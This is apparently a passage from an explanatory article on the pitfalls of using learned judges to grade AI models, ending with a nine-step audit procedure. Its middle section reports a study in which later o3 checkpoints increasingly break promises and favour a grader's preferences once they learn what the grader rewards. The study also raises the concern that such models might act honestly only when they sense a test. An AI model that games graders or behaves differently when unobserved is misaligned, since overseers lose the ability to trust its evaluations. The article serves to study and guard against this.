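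A judge can also be more accurate than the tested model and still save few human labels. In the worked example, before the model is trained, 200 human labels used with the judge are as useful as about 320 without it. Training the model to satisfy a similar judge makes the test judge more lenient and less useful. The 200 labels are then only as useful as about 227 without the judge, although the judge grades about 65 per cent of the answers correctly and the model gets only about 50 per cent right.

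A judge can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that passes 90 per cent of its answers at random will agree with the truth on 82 per cent of them, and its pass rate will match the model's accuracy. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

Rankings can go wrong for a similar reason. Suppose the judge answers yes-or-no questions and marks a model's answer right when it matches its own. If several models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it misses, the judge marks those extra correct answers wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that it then ranks the best of these models last. In a less extreme test, using Llama 3 70B as the judge, which was 79 per cent accurate on a set of exam questions, badly distorted the ranking of the ten leading models.

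### Models that side with the grader

A model may exploit a grader without representing it, because training reinforces whatever features the grader scores highly. It may also learn to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested this second possibility on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

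When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and a company leadership that values honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that values completing tasks. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

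An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

They also taught the models that the grader and users preferred different coding styles. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader's style more on average, though the strength of the trend varied. The models' choices changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and developers. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

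The experiments covered one training run, and the versions tested had not received the safety training that a released model would. The promise test compared copies from only two points in that run. Documents about honesty may have made both copies more honest than usual, so the difference between their rates is more informative than either rate alone.

These results weaken one of the usual protections, an unrelated test judge. Such a judge can expose a model that has learned one grader's peculiar weaknesses, but it may not expose one that looks for clues about whatever grader it faces. That model could score well on an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty, then behave differently when it sees no sign of a grader. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised a stated conflict between user and grader as a test, so they changed the models' beliefs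 through training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt.

### When a model rates its own share of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured.

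To build the measure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and models carried out the work, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was. Separating the two roles may reduce the effect of asking a model to rate its own work, but the rater still comes from the same model family as the model whose work it rates.

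A constant tendency to overrate Claude's role cannot explain the whole increase. If the same rater produced both figures, it can have wrongly rated only about 1 per cent of February's work as led by Claude, because the total with that rating was below that. But the rater's errors may have become more common as the work changed. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, so many more tasks may have been close to the boundary between collaborating with Claude and being led by it. If Claude led 20 per cent of the work and the rater wrongly rated 7.5 per cent of the rest as led by Claude, the estimate would also be 26 per cent. Experts could test this by rating random samples of the February and August tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

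Outside evaluators can help only if readers learn enough about the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR, which evaluates AI models, could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations ongoing access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads.

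### An audit procedure

A developer who uses a learned grader for a test can limit these problems with the following steps.

1. Write down what counts as a good answer before testing. Use a program or an answer key for anything it can check, and a learned grader only for the rest.
2. Choose a test judge with a different developer, base model and preference data from the training grader. Do not use its scores to train the model or select a checkpoint, because repeated selection also favours answers that exploit the judge.
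3. Hide who wrote each answer. In pairwise tests, run every comparison in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie.
4. For each new model, have qualified people label a random sample of its answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Have two people label some of the same answers to measure how often they disagree.
5. Check that the sample contains enough bad answers. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, 200 labelled answers will include only about ten bad ones, too few for a precise estimate of how often the judge passes them.
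6. Report the uncorrected and corrected scores, the number of human labels, and the judge's pass rates for good and bad answers, all with confidence intervals. Give the pass rates separately for each model. If the judge separates good answers from bad ones poorly, rely mainly on the human labels.
7. Score the same answers with a second, unrelated judge. If two judges disagree on 20 per cent of pass-or-fail verdicts, at least one of them is wrong on 10 per cent or more of the answers. Have people examine the disagreements, but keep these labels separate from the random sample, because they come from unusually difficult cases. Also check a few answers on which the judges agree, since both may have the same fault.
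8. Look for answers written to influence the grader instead of helping the user. Keep grading files and instructions out of the tested model's reach, and have a person read some of the highest-scoring answers.
9. Repeat the human labelling after any further training, even if the judge and the test questions stay the same.
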